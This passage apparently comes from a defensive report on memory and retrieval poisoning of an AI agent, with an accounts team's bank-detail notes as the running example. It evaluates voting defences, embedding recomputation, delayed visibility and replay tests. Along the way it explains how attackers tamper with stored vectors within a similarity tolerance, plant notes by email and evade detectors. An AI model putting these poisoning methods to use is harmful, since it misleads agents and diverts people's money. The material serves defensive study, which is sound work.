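The protection weakens quickly as planted notes accumulate, which seriously limits its use against slow poisoning. The calculated limit rises to 40% with two planted notes among the 20 and to 68% with three. The proof assumes that an attacker needs three malicious replies out of five. With three possible labels, two malicious replies could tie with two correct ones, so the limit holds only if the system breaks ties safely. The defence requires ten model calls per request instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

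A rival method, A-MemGuard, compares replies with and without memory. It allowed only 3.8% of attacks in the same setting but offers no guarantee. The difference between about 17 and 36 successful attacks in 450 trials is probably not due to chance, although Sharma calls the two results comparable.

### Recomputing vectors from the text

A store usually keeps each note's embedding next to its text, and a signature can't show that the two match. Someone with write access could pair a harmless text with an embedding that makes the agent retrieve it for unrelated requests. A reviewer reading the text would see nothing wrong. The drift monitor could also give wrong results if it computed distances from the stored embeddings.

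The obvious check is to embed the text again and accept the stored vector if the two are close enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show how much room this leaves an attacker. For each query whose correct document ranks first, let the margin be the angle to the nearest wrong document minus the angle to the correct one. If the check tolerates a cosine similarity as low as τ, an attacker can turn the wrong document's vector by up to arccos τ. The exposed queries are therefore those with

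margin < arccos τ.

Median margins on a standard set of questions were only 5.2 and 7.4 degrees for the two embedding models. A tolerance of 0.999, or about 2.6 degrees, left 25% and 17% of queries exposed. A tolerance loose enough to accept the 8-bit version's normal errors left 98% to 100% exposed. At the looser tolerance, an attack on a small offline device lowered its share of correct answers from 75% to 39%.

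Many databases also compress their vectors, so a check has to tolerate larger errors. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered 60 vectors in a compressed store of 57,638 documents. All 60 passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targets. They then blocked all 60 by compressing each recomputed vector in the same way and comparing its code with the stored one. This check accepts a mismatch only where rounding could explain it, and then replaces the stored code with the recomputed one.

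The accounts team can replace every stored vector with one it computes itself. A laptop's graphics processor embedded the 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with the smaller model, so 14,000 notes should not take long. Comparing the old vectors with the new ones before replacing them would show whether anyone had tampered with them. Neither step detects a false statement with a correct embedding, which is what an attacker plants by email.

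### Delaying new entries

A note can do no harm until the agent retrieves it. Xu and colleagues compared several rules for new documents in a store that receives them continuously. One rule hides each document until a verifier approves it. Their own rule makes the document visible at once but hides it again if the verifier hasn't approved it by a deadline. A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a backlog at the verifier can't delay it. An unapproved document therefore stays visible for at most

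deadline + the time the system needs to hide it.

In the backlog test, a one-second deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7, but it also made every clean document disappear temporarily before the verifier approved it. Hiding documents until approval reduced the median to zero, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of about 3 milliseconds.

Those results assume a verifier that makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tested a real detector. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents of the kind used to develop it, but only 4 of 64 of a different kind, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. Any poison it approved stayed visible, with or without a deadline.

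For the accounts team, a delay of weeks would be more useful than one of seconds because it would give the weekly tests time to detect poisoning. With a four-week delay on new bank-detail notes, the count would have raised an alarm in six of the ten rising trials before the agent could use any test note. Genuine changes of bank details would also wait four weeks unless someone confirmed them with the supplier first. The team could limit the delay to the few kinds of note that can redirect money.

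### Replaying known requests

The replay test described earlier runs the same requests against today's store and a trusted older copy, so it can also list the notes that have newly entered the top five results. These notes have gained influence, even if they are too few to affect a drift statistic.

The choice of requests largely determines what this finds. Xu and colleagues wrote poison for particular queries and checked which other queries retrieved it. In their tests with real text, the poison was retrieved by 75% to 88% of the queries it was written for, 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic and none of 40 queries on unrelated topics. If each request on the right topic has a 12% chance of retrieving a planted note, the team needs about 18 different requests on that topic for a 90% chance of retrieving it at least once. At 38%, it needs five.

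The accounts team should therefore write many varied requests on each high-risk subject and fewer on harmless ones, and regularly add new requests based on what users ask. Even then, a note triggered only by an unusual phrase would probably go undetected.
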